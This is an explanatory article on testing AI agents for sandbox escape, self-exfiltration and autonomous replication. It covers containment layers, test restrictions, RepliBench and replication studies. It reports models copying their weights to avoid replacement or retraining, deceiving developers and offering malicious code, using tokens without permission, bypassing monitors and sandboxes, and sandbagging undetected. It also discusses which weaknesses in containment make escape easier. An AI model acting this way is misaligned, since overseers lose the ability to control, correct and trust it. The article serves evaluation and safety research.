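# Testing AI systems for escape capabilities inside sandboxes

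## What the tests measure and how they are contained

An escape-capability test measures whether an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions, could get out of its developer's control and keep itself running afterwards. Evaluators let the agent try inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent groups such as METR also run them.

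### From one copy to many

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's internal software finds the file containing its own weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that define the model. Copying that file to a machine outside the company is self-exfiltration. The agent needs money for computing, so it takes on freelance programming under a false name, opens an account with a cloud provider and rents processors, which is resource acquisition. It installs the weights there and starts a second copy of itself, which looks for another machine. If the copies can keep this up without human help, the agent is capable of autonomous replication.

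A model can have some of these abilities without the others. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold that covers a model's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install its weights on new systems and switch strategy when one fails. The threshold deliberately excludes self-exfiltration because it also had to bound the risk if thieves stole the weights or an insider leaked them.

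Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for measuring the copying step in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* includes his rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once the model runs on somebody else's servers, the developer can contact their owner but may not get a response. Copies and backups are so easy to make that nobody could count on finding all of them. This is a strong reason to test before release, because a warning has little use after the model has copied itself.

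Governments worry more broadly about loss of control. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed, defines this as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Its contributors judged that current AI systems are not capable of this, though their capabilities are growing. In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those providers must always assess loss of control and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

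### Capability and propensity

The EU code directs providers to look at a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do without being told to. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability and misalignment with human intent as an example of a propensity. Evaluators need different experiments to test capabilities and propensities.

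Evaluators test capability by instructing a model to do something specific, such as copy a set of weights to a certain server. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) reports that advanced models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so", which is a result about capability because the models were told to escape.

Developers train models to refuse unethical requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the test results. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so their overseers edited the refusals out. They replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue. One attempt to phish the password of a student who had consented needed ten of these edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

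To test a model's propensity to escape, evaluators give it the means and a possible motive but don't instruct it to escape. Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card* quotes an early case from OpenAI's safety documentation for its o1 model. The model found memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases it tried to copy out its "weights" (the quotation marks are OpenAI's) and overwrite the new model.

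The 2% rate does not show whether an attempt on real weights would have worked, or that o1 lacked the skill in the other 98% of cases. The rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because a widely used model may meet a similar situation far more often than any test can repeat it. Capability scores measure skill but not how likely a model is to use it. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a perfect score on the institute's replication benchmark would not show that a model would attempt replication spontaneously.

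### The layers of containment

Containment covers all the measures that keep a tested agent from affecting real systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes between training, which shapes what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which alone limits what it can do. This matches the distinction between propensity and capability.

In a February 2026 drill at Anthropic, a colleague tricked an employee into pasting a harmless-looking prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Because the request came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model-level defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only blocks on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

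In a typical test, the model runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the evaluation program sends the model's commands into the sandbox one at a time. An agent can therefore leave the sandbox without self-exfiltrating. One commenter under the forum post *But have the weights left the server?* argued that the weights sit on an inference server, which laboratories guard far more closely than the machine that executes the agent's commands. Another commenter suggested that the program surrounding the model could escape without the weights and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model at its developer's expense. Both were outsiders reasoning about how laboratories arrange their machines, but UK AISI does use the separation they assumed.

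The lightest barrier around the commands is process isolation, in which the operating system restricts a single program. Claude Code's version lets the agent write only inside its working folder and blocks its network access by default.

A container gives the agent what looks like its own machine, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything that runs on it. METR's *Isolation Levels* lists stronger options. One puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. Another is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

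Filesystem limits control which of the host's folders the agent can see or change. UK AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, blocks write access to these folders unless the evaluator overrides the rule. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that an agent with write access could change the settings of later tests and give them more privileges than intended.

Network blocks restrict a sandbox's outgoing traffic. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a policy under which a sandbox can reach only the other containers in the same test and an internal address lookup, unless someone opts in to more access. Inspect also turns the network off by default, but a custom configuration replaces that setting, and the underlying container software then allows outbound internet access unless the configuration blocks it. Network blocks don't apply outside the sandbox, so they can't stop a web search that runs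 on the model provider's servers. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

Data can also leak from a sandbox through approved addresses. One of Anthropic's products needed to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its sandbox allowed those connections. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, even though every sandbox rule worked as designed.

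The simplest way to protect credentials, the passwords and keys that open real accounts, is to keep them out of the sandbox so that the agent cannot steal them. METR uses a trusted program outside the sandbox to make all the calls to the model, and the agent's environment contains neither the service's key nor its address.

These measures restrict where an agent can go much more than what it does there. For high-risk tests, METR therefore recommends that a person review the agent's actions live, with the power to stop the run. People tire of reviewing actions, however, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Evaluators are presumably more alert than customers, but it would be unwise to rely on their alertness in a dangerous test.

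### Construct and ecological validity

Even a perfectly contained test can mislead if it lacks construct validity or ecological validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems lacks it when the pupils barely read the language, because their marks reflect their reading ability. A test has ecological validity if behaviour in the test matches behaviour in the real setting. A driving test lacks it if a learner keeps to the speed limit with the examiner in the car but drives much faster alone the next day.

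Kinniment and colleagues ran into both problems. During one run, their web-browsing tool had a bug that stopped the agent from typing into a page. If the overseer had not stepped in, the run would have measured the quality of the tool. In another task, the agent had to make sure that the program it depended on would restart after a crash. The real program ran on a different machine, so the evaluators placed a stand-in where the agent could find it. The agent then issued a command that, outside the test, would have shut down the program and ended the agent's own run. Because the target was a stand-in, the agent kept running.

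### The 2023 report

This kind of testing took shape in that study, by researchers at METR, then called ARC Evals. They built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Claude. In each, a small program gave the model a goal, ran whatever commands it wrote and returned the output to it.

The easiest of the 12 tasks was searching a filesystem for a password. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and phishing a student's university login was among the hardest. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that fails them is very unlikely to manage real-world replication, though one that passes them all might still fail at it.

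Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia and one listed the day's most-read news articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The failures were mundane. In the phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form. In other runs, agents kept repeating a failing command or made up names and email addresses they couldn't find.

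Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication, but they did not extend that conclusion to near-future agents. Someone could build a better agent around the same model or train the model further, and the next generation might use a hundred times as much effective computing power. One result hinted that further training could help even when it wasn't aimed at replication. The public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more of the tasks than an earlier version.

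Success on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that the most capable internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Such a deployment need not involve copying weights to an outside machine. The Singapore agenda stated in 2026 that tests still cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

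### The dilemma

The most valid test of whether an agent can escape would give it its real weights, an open network and some money, then check whether a copy appeared elsewhere. But if the agent succeeded, the test would cause the accident it is meant to prevent, and if Leike is right about copies, nobody could reverse it.

In 2023 the compromise was human oversight. The agents had real internet access and, for some tasks, real cloud accounts, while overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world. The overseers diverted the phishing emails to themselves and decided how the student would have replied. This worked because the agents were slow and mostly failed. UK AISI's engineers have since observed that safe evaluation gets harder as models become more capable, and the results for capable models matter most. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under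 control* recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, stuck on a problem in a hacking test, broke out of its sandbox and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

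## How each restriction changes what is tested

Most evaluators deal with this dilemma by taking the dangerous parts out of the test. They replace the weights with a dummy file and real keys with fake ones, and they cut off network access. Each change makes the test safer but also changes what it measures. A restriction that removes a barrier that would stop the agent in the real world makes the agent's score too high, while one that removes a route the agent could have used makes the score too low.

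A score that is too low is usually worse for safety than one that is too high, because a developer may release a model that can escape. A score that is too high mostly wastes time and money, though a developer who sees enough false alarms may start to ignore them.

### Filesystem limits

A filesystem limit lets the agent see only a small, tidy set of folders. A working company machine is messier and may hold old scripts, forgotten keys and notes between colleagues, which agents are good at using. Anthropic has seen Claude models search the saved history of a code project for the answers to a coding test. An agent can't exploit files that the sandbox doesn't contain, so the limit removes real escape routes and lowers the score.

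Evaluators also tend to start every run from a clean copy of the sandbox. This makes runs comparable, but it stops an agent from leaving a note or a half-finished program to use in a later run. An agent that works inside a company for weeks may well be able to save work this way.

A smaller effect works in the other direction, because the target file is easy to find in a sandbox that holds almost nothing else. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too risky to release widely, Anthropic wrote that leaking the weights undetected would take considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems. An agent needs very little of either to find the file in the sandbox.

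### Dummy weights

In a typical weight-copying test, evaluators put a dummy file in the sandbox, label it as the model's weights and watch whether the agent sends it to another machine. They use a dummy partly for safety and partly because the real weights are usually on another computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model got out of a secured sandbox computer after a researcher told it to try, but did not access its own weights, which were on a different computer.

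The supposed weights in OpenAI's o1 test were a stand-in of this kind. Anthropic staged a similar scenario for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Willison, the company showed the model evidence that someone was about to retrain it for military use by Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and the model tried to copy out a backup of its weights. Both tests measure propensity and are weak evidence of skill, because copying a file between two machines takes one or two routine commands.

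Real weights have protections that a dummy file lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) and has tightened the rules on who can open them. xAI reasons in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that a rogue AI would have to manipulate people and hack systems to get its weights out. An agent can copy an unprotected file from an open folder without doing either, so the score is too high as a measure of its capability to self-exfiltrate.

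The size of the dummy file also matters, because an agent has to go unnoticed for as long as the transfer takes. Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic from a machine to 1 MB per second. Sending a 1 GB dummy file would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Sending 1 TB of real weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Suppose also that someone checks the traffic once an hour, with a 2% chance of noticing the transfer each time. The dummy will probably be gone before the first check, and its overall chance of getting through is above 99%. The real transfer faces about 277 checks, and its chance of getting past all of them is 0.98^277, or roughly 0.4%. A faster link greatly narrows this gap. At 100 MB per second, the terabyte leaves in under three hours, which makes the dummy a much fairer substitute.

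Some researchers avoid dummy weights by using models whose weights anyone can download, so that a leak would do no harm. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) tested 32 such models, with ten trials each. A trial counted as a success only if a second copy of the model and the agent program was running on the target machine and answered queries. Eleven of the 32 models managed this at least once. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion.

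This design tests whether the copy works, which a test with a dummy file cannot do. But the researchers defined the task as copying to a device the agent could already access, and they built the testbed from containers on a physical server. The agent did not have to get past encryption or a security team, or send anything over a slow outside link. The result is good evidence that these models could install themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could escape.

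Pan and colleagues say they could not run the same test on OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini because outsiders can reach those models only through the developer's servers. A copied agent program would stop working if the developer switched the servers off. Outside evaluators of such a model have to substitute a dummy file or another model's weights.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes another copying test with real weights, this time on an isolated network. The agent that does the copying receives a username, a password and administrator rights on the target machine in its instructions. Its part of the test starts after the break-in, so its success rate doesn't measure how hard the break-in would be.

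### Planted credentials

If evaluators keep every credential out of the sandbox, as METR does, the agent can't steal one, but the evaluators don't learn whether it would have. To find that out, evaluators plant fake credentials in the sandbox.

*EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that write and store new skills for themselves, gave each risky run a fresh home folder with fake keys for a cloud provider and other services. It also put fake secrets among the settings that programs read when they start. Some of the skills the agents stored contained harmful code, or a payload, that could collect such secrets and send them to an attacker's server. In the test, that server was a program on the same machine that logged every request. The study counted a "callback" each time a payload reached the server, and no real credential left the machine.

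A callback is good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show what real access would have yielded. A real key might open only some systems, or all of them if it belongs to an administrator. It might have expired. The provider might ask for a second proof of identity when somebody uses the key from an unfamiliar address, or the owner might get an alert and cancel it within minutes. The test can't show which of these would have happened because the fake key doesn't open any systems. Concluding that an agent that used the key would have gained a rented server therefore requires a guess about the real key.

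A planted key that doesn't work can make the score too high or too low, depending on what the evaluators count. The score is too high if they treat every use of the key as a successful theft, and too low if they count only what the agent gained afterwards, because even a very capable agent can gain nothing with it.

Evaluators can narrow this gap by planting something that takes work to break into. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It hid a second copy of the text in the infrastructure around the exercise, which was off-limits to the agent. Stealing that copy took about as much skill as solving some of the easier problems. At maximum reasoning effort, the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4%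 of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

An attack on these services is more informative than a callback from a dead key because it shows some ability as well as willingness, although OpenAI itself put the weakness there.

### Simulated services

A mocked website or cloud provider takes the test further than a key that doesn't work, because the model gets a response and can continue to the next step. But mocks usually leave out the obstacles a real attempt would meet. A real provider checks identities and payment details, and a real person may get suspicious and stop replying.

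NIST, the US standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an agent has to take over step by step. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The agency noted that nobody defends the simulated network and that actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. The designers also built in a path to a complete takeover, which an attacker on a real network can't be sure exists. For these reasons, the score overstates how well the model would do against a well-defended company.

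UK AISI went further when it tested Astra before release and simulated the whole environment. Other language models made up the reply to every command, and Astra could not reach a real network. It was given a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the scope of the exercise. Among other things, it offered malicious code to an open-source project, invented people to deceive the project's developers and made honest contributions to win their trust.

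We can learn from the runs that Astra will try such things in this kind of setting, but not whether the deception would have worked, because any developer who answered was also a language model. Real developers might be more suspicious, or busier and more careless, and nobody can work out which from the simulation.

A simulator can also make the score too low. If an agent tries something the designers didn't foresee, the simulator may return an error where the real system would have allowed the action.

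OpenAI tried to measure how realistic one of its simulators was. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra in place of the original model and a language model simulating the tools. A language model judge then compared each replay with the original and labeled one of them as real. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would choose it 50% of the time, so the simulator was fairly convincing, at least to that judge.

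In one replay, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking for permission. This setting is more natural than one with a planted key, but the simulator still produced the tool responses. The replay therefore shows that Astra would use the token, but not what it would have found in a real system.

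PropensityBench, a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios with simulated tools, has an especially wide gap between choosing an action and being able to carry it out. One of its four subjects is self-proliferation, roughly the same as autonomous replication. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, models under pressure often chose high-risk tools even when they lacked the ability to carry out the action. This finding is useful for judging propensity, but it doesn't show that the models are capable of those actions.

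### A blocked network

Blocking network access takes away more of an agent's options than any other restriction. The agent can't look up instructions, download a missing program, rent a server or write to a person who might help. Kinniment and colleagues could ask their agents to make a phone call through an online service because those agents had real internet access. In a sealed test, evaluators have to drop such tasks or simulate them. If they drop them, the test covers only what an agent can do within a closed set of machines, and the score understates the agent's ability to replicate autonomously.

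How much a restricted network makes a test underestimate an agent's capability depends on the task. Pan and colleagues also ran a harsher version of their copying test, in which the target machine had a restricted network, incomplete software and too little disk space, and some runs still succeeded. A missing network may only inconvenience an agent that already has the weights and a place to put them, but it stops an agent that has to earn money first.

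Evaluators often make up for the blocked network by putting what the agent needs inside the sandbox. Pan and colleagues, for example, installed basic software tools on the target in advance. Each tool or file provided this way removes a step the agent might have got wrong, which brings the score back up a little.

Testers can also simulate one small part of the internet. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task on a machine that could connect only to a simulated message board. The board already held posts encouraging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. The board simulated only contact with other agents, and OpenAI had revised it repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour, so the percentages are useful for comparing the two models but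 not for predicting what either would do online.

### Caps on time, tokens and compute

Evaluators usually limit a test in hours or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For one set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. NIST allowed Kimi K3 40 times as many tokens, 100 million, for each attempt on its longer exercise. Pan and colleagues stopped their largest models after two hours.

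Token caps mostly make the score too low. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average within its limit. An agent that runs out of tokens at step 17 may have been permanently stuck or may have just needed another hour, and only a longer run can show which.

The length of the testing period also affects what can be tested. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* stresses Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The company was most worried about long runs with network access, which were hard to test in a short period.

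A budget can also make an agent look more capable than it would be outside the sandbox, because evaluators provide for free the computing power that an escaped agent would have to earn or steal. Agents can also retry without consequence in a test. Anthropic argues in its risk report that its monitoring would probably detect a failed attempt to copy out real weights and give the company time to add protections. If that is right, an agent that succeeds on its fifth try in a sandbox might never get a fifth try outside. This depends on the monitoring working, and Anthropic itself rates its monitoring as only a weak protection against this risk.

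### Safeguards switched off

Developers release models with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors for misbehaviour and standing instructions about when to ask for permission. Evaluators often switch these off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test the same way.

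Evaluators have a good reason to test without filters. If a filter stops the agent at the first step, they learn only that the filter works, not what the model could do without it. Thieves who stole the weights would run the model without any filter, so a score from an unfiltered test is about right for that situation. It is too high for the product that ordinary customers use.

A fixed discount would not correct for this, because the effect of a safeguard differs from model to model. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to stop and get the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data exfiltration was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

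A safeguard missing from a test might have done little to stop the model anyway. For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic relies on either a sandbox or a filter that blocks risky actions, and it thinks Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of them. Evaluators can also leave a safeguard on and test whether the model tries to get around it. In one OpenAI test, a second model refused to let the agent run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up, while Astra made no attempt.

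### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | What it removes | What the test then measures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem limits | Leftover files and keys; the chance to build on an earlier run | What the agent can do with the files that evaluators chose | Mostly too low |
| Dummy weights | Encryption, access rules and size; the need to go unnoticed and to get the copy running | Whether the agent tries to copy a file, and whether it can | Too high |
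| Planted credentials | Everything that a real key opens, and the checks and alerts that protect it | Whether the agent takes a key and tries to use it | Too high if every use counts as a theft; too low if only later gains count |
| Simulated services | Defenders, identity checks and wary people; routes that the designers did not foresee | Which steps the agent takes against a cooperative stand-in | Mostly too high |
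| Blocked network | Downloads, rented machines and outside help | What the agent can do within a closed set of machines | Mostly too low |
| Caps on time, tokens and compute | Long runs and further attempts | What the agent can do on a fixed budget that somebody else pays for | Mostly too low |
| Safeguards switched off | Filters, monitors and standing instructions | What the bare model does | Too high for the released product; about right for stolen weights |

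Most tests combine several of these restrictions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. NIST's test of Kimi K3 had no defenders, which raises the score, and a token cap, which lowers it. Nobody knows the size of either error. Luck adds more uncertainty, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval), even on that exact simulation.

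### What a failed run can mean

Suppose that an agent's task is to copy a dummy file to another machine, and the run ends with the file still in its folder. There are at least five explanations:

- The model could not do it. This is what a failure means in a capability test that works properly.
- It had no route. The network rules may have blocked every path to the other machine, or a tool may have been broken, like the browser in the 2023 study that could not type into a page.
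- It refused. Kinniment and colleagues edited refusals out for this reason. A milder version is an agent that stops to ask for permission and never gets an answer. In UK AISI's simulation Astra often asked the user before it acted, and it only sometimes went ahead when all it got back was an automated message.
- It suspected a test and behaved differently from how it would elsewhere.
- It ran out of time or tokens while it was still making progress.

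All five explanations look the same in a table of scores, but only the first is reassuring about capability. A refusal is mildly reassuring about propensity, at least for requests worded that way. A missing route or an exhausted budget is not evidence of the model's limits.

Evaluators can distinguish some of the reasons an agent fails. If a person can finish the task in the same sandbox with the same tools, the task is possible there. Evaluators can also rerun the test with ten times the budget to see whether the cap caused the failure. Refusals are usually obvious from the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages and commands.

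Deliberate failure is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting the monitors the company had built to detect such behavior. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but it means a clean report from those monitors is weak evidence that the model didn't fail on purpose.

Successful runs should also be checked. NIST warns that if a model solves a task in a way the task's designers did not intend, the evaluation may not measure what they think it does. For example, an agent that finds the answer in a stray file has not shown that it can break into anything. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, to make sure that cheating has not inflated them.

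### When nothing happens in 150 runs

Suppose the evaluators have ruled out the trivial explanations, and the agent fails all 150 runs of the test. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because rare events often don't occur in a short series.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one run fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 150 independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^150. The usual convention is to find the *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^150 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0198, or about 2%. A series with no successes would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were higher than that, but a rate of 2% or lower can't be ruled out. For large numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this limit.

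At a 2% success rate, about 200 of 10,000 agents would succeed if each made one attempt under the same conditions. A test of 150 runs is fairly large. Pan and colleagues ran only ten trials per model, so by the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 26% for each of the 21 models that never copied themselves.

When Apollo Research, an evaluation company, tested Astra for OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario. At that rate, a series of 150 runs would have about a 77% chance of containing no cases. Real breakouts from tests may be rarer still. Anthropic audited 141,006 past evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, and at that rate it would take some 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance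 of seeing even one breakout. Most of the audited runs presumably offered no open route to the internet, so the rate among those that did must have been higher.

The 2% bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If the same faulty network rule blocks all 150, they provide no more evidence than one run. The same is true, to a lesser degree, if every run starts from the same prompt and the agent repeats the same early mistake.

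Developers draw firm conclusions from such tests. Meta announced that its evaluations "confirm" that its Muse Spark model lacks the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks. "Confirm" is a strong word for the result of any finite number of runs, and Meta itself says that no evaluation is exhaustive, which is why it also monitors live traffic.

Even a very long series of runs would bound the rate only for the environment the evaluators used. OpenAI wrote of its planted services that a zero attack rate "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Astra never touched those services, but it went out of scope in 12% of runs in UK AISI's simulation. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 runs in 500. At that rate, a set of 150 runs would have had a better than even chance of showing no out-of-scope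 behavior.

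## Testing the parts of an escape instead of the whole

In a test of a complete escape, an agent that never finds the weights scores zero, and so does one that does everything except keep its new server running. A complete test is also the most dangerous kind to run. Many evaluators therefore split the escape into parts and test each one separately, as Kinniment and colleagues did with their 12 tasks in 2023. The score can then rise gradually as models improve, and evaluators can seal off or simulate each part. But it is harder than it looks to infer from these results whether an agent could complete a whole escape.

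### RepliBench

The most systematic of these tests is *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark for autonomous replication. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. The engineer writes the failure at the top of a diagram and the events that could cause it underneath, then breaks down each event in the same way until every branch ends in something small enough to check. The diagram joins events with "and" if they must all happen, or with "or" if any one of them would be enough.

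The event at the top of RepliBench's tree is an AI agent replicating across the internet. The institute concluded that the agent would need four abilities, and it wrote tests for each:

- Obtaining weights. In one task, the agent has to move a set of model weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption.
- Replicating onto compute. The agent has to install a model and an agent program on a network of machines, and the evaluators check whether the copy can then do the same.
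- Obtaining resources. The agent has to sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, with simulated confirmation by email and text message.
- Persistence. The agent has to build a system for controlling a network of machines remotely, following a fixed specification.

These four branches divide into 20 task families, which include easier and harder variants. The institute's blog post gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram caption. The institute reports its main results by family, so the discrepancy does not affect them. All the tasks run in sandboxes, and the institute simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, wherever possible.

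None of the seven models in the post could do all the parts. The best one had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest variants.

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. It suits a safety test because an agent that can retry needs to succeed only once, but it makes a model look more dependable than it is. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 0.5 when *p* ≈ 0.067. A model can therefore reach a pass@10 of 50% on a task while failing about 93% of its attempts. The institute wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the core subtasks. A pass@10 above 50% isn't enough to show this, though it may well be true.

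The models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, rent a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They were much worse at setting up agents that would keep running and at getting weights past the more realistic defences. Every model failed the identity check, a simple version of the "Know Your Customer" checks that financial companies run on new clients. It required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Some models tried to draw the card with a basic graphics program, but the results were unconvincing.

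### The trend after 2023

UK AISI later reported that the average success rate across 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. These are plain success rates, so comparing them with the pass@10 scores doesn't show progress or decline.

The gains were uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models still did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, and they still struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require a model to carry out several steps in a row without being noticed.

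That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The institute expected the identity check to become much easier, because better image generators had come out after it ran the test. A model's failure on that task in 2025 is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model released in late 2026 would fail.

### Milestones and human help

Google DeepMind built a set of tasks for self-proliferation, its term for autonomous replication, a year before RepliBench. *Gemma 2* (2024), the company's report on its open-weight model of that name, includes results for three models on ten challenges, such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. No model completed any of the challenges from start to finish, including the easiest, which was installing a Bitcoin wallet.

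Scoring only completed challenges would have given all three models zero and made them look equally incapable, so the researchers added two finer measures. They divided the challenges into 45 milestones and tested each model on every one. They also estimated how many bits of help each model would need from an expert to finish. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so an expert who picks the best of eight possible next steps supplies three bits.

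| Model | Challenges completed | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

The two measures give different impressions of progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but the help it needed fell by only 15%. The expert would still have had to give the newer model about 1,100 bits of help per challenge, though someone who saw only the milestones might think it was over halfway to replicating itself.

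In two of the challenges, Gemini 1.5 Pro also passed every milestone DeepMind had divided the task into, but it could not complete the whole task.

Measuring how much help an agent needs is also useful because a real agent might find a person willing to assist it. A help score gives some idea of how much that person would have to contribute, whereas a pass-or-fail score would be the same whether the agent needed one phone call or a full-time engineer.

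### Copying the whole agent

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, required the agent to copy itself completely by installing its own model and its own agent program. In the earlier tests by DeepMind, OpenAI and METR, the agent installed some other language model, such as Mistral-7B. The Fudan researchers considered a complete copy more dangerous because it could in principle make further copies.

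The agent had to reach four milestones: get access to the target machine, transfer the files, start the model and start the agent program. It had no written procedure, and the researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the agent would have to notice what was missing. It planned three steps ahead at each turn and revised the plan when a command failed. One successful run began with a vague three-line plan and took 32 turns.

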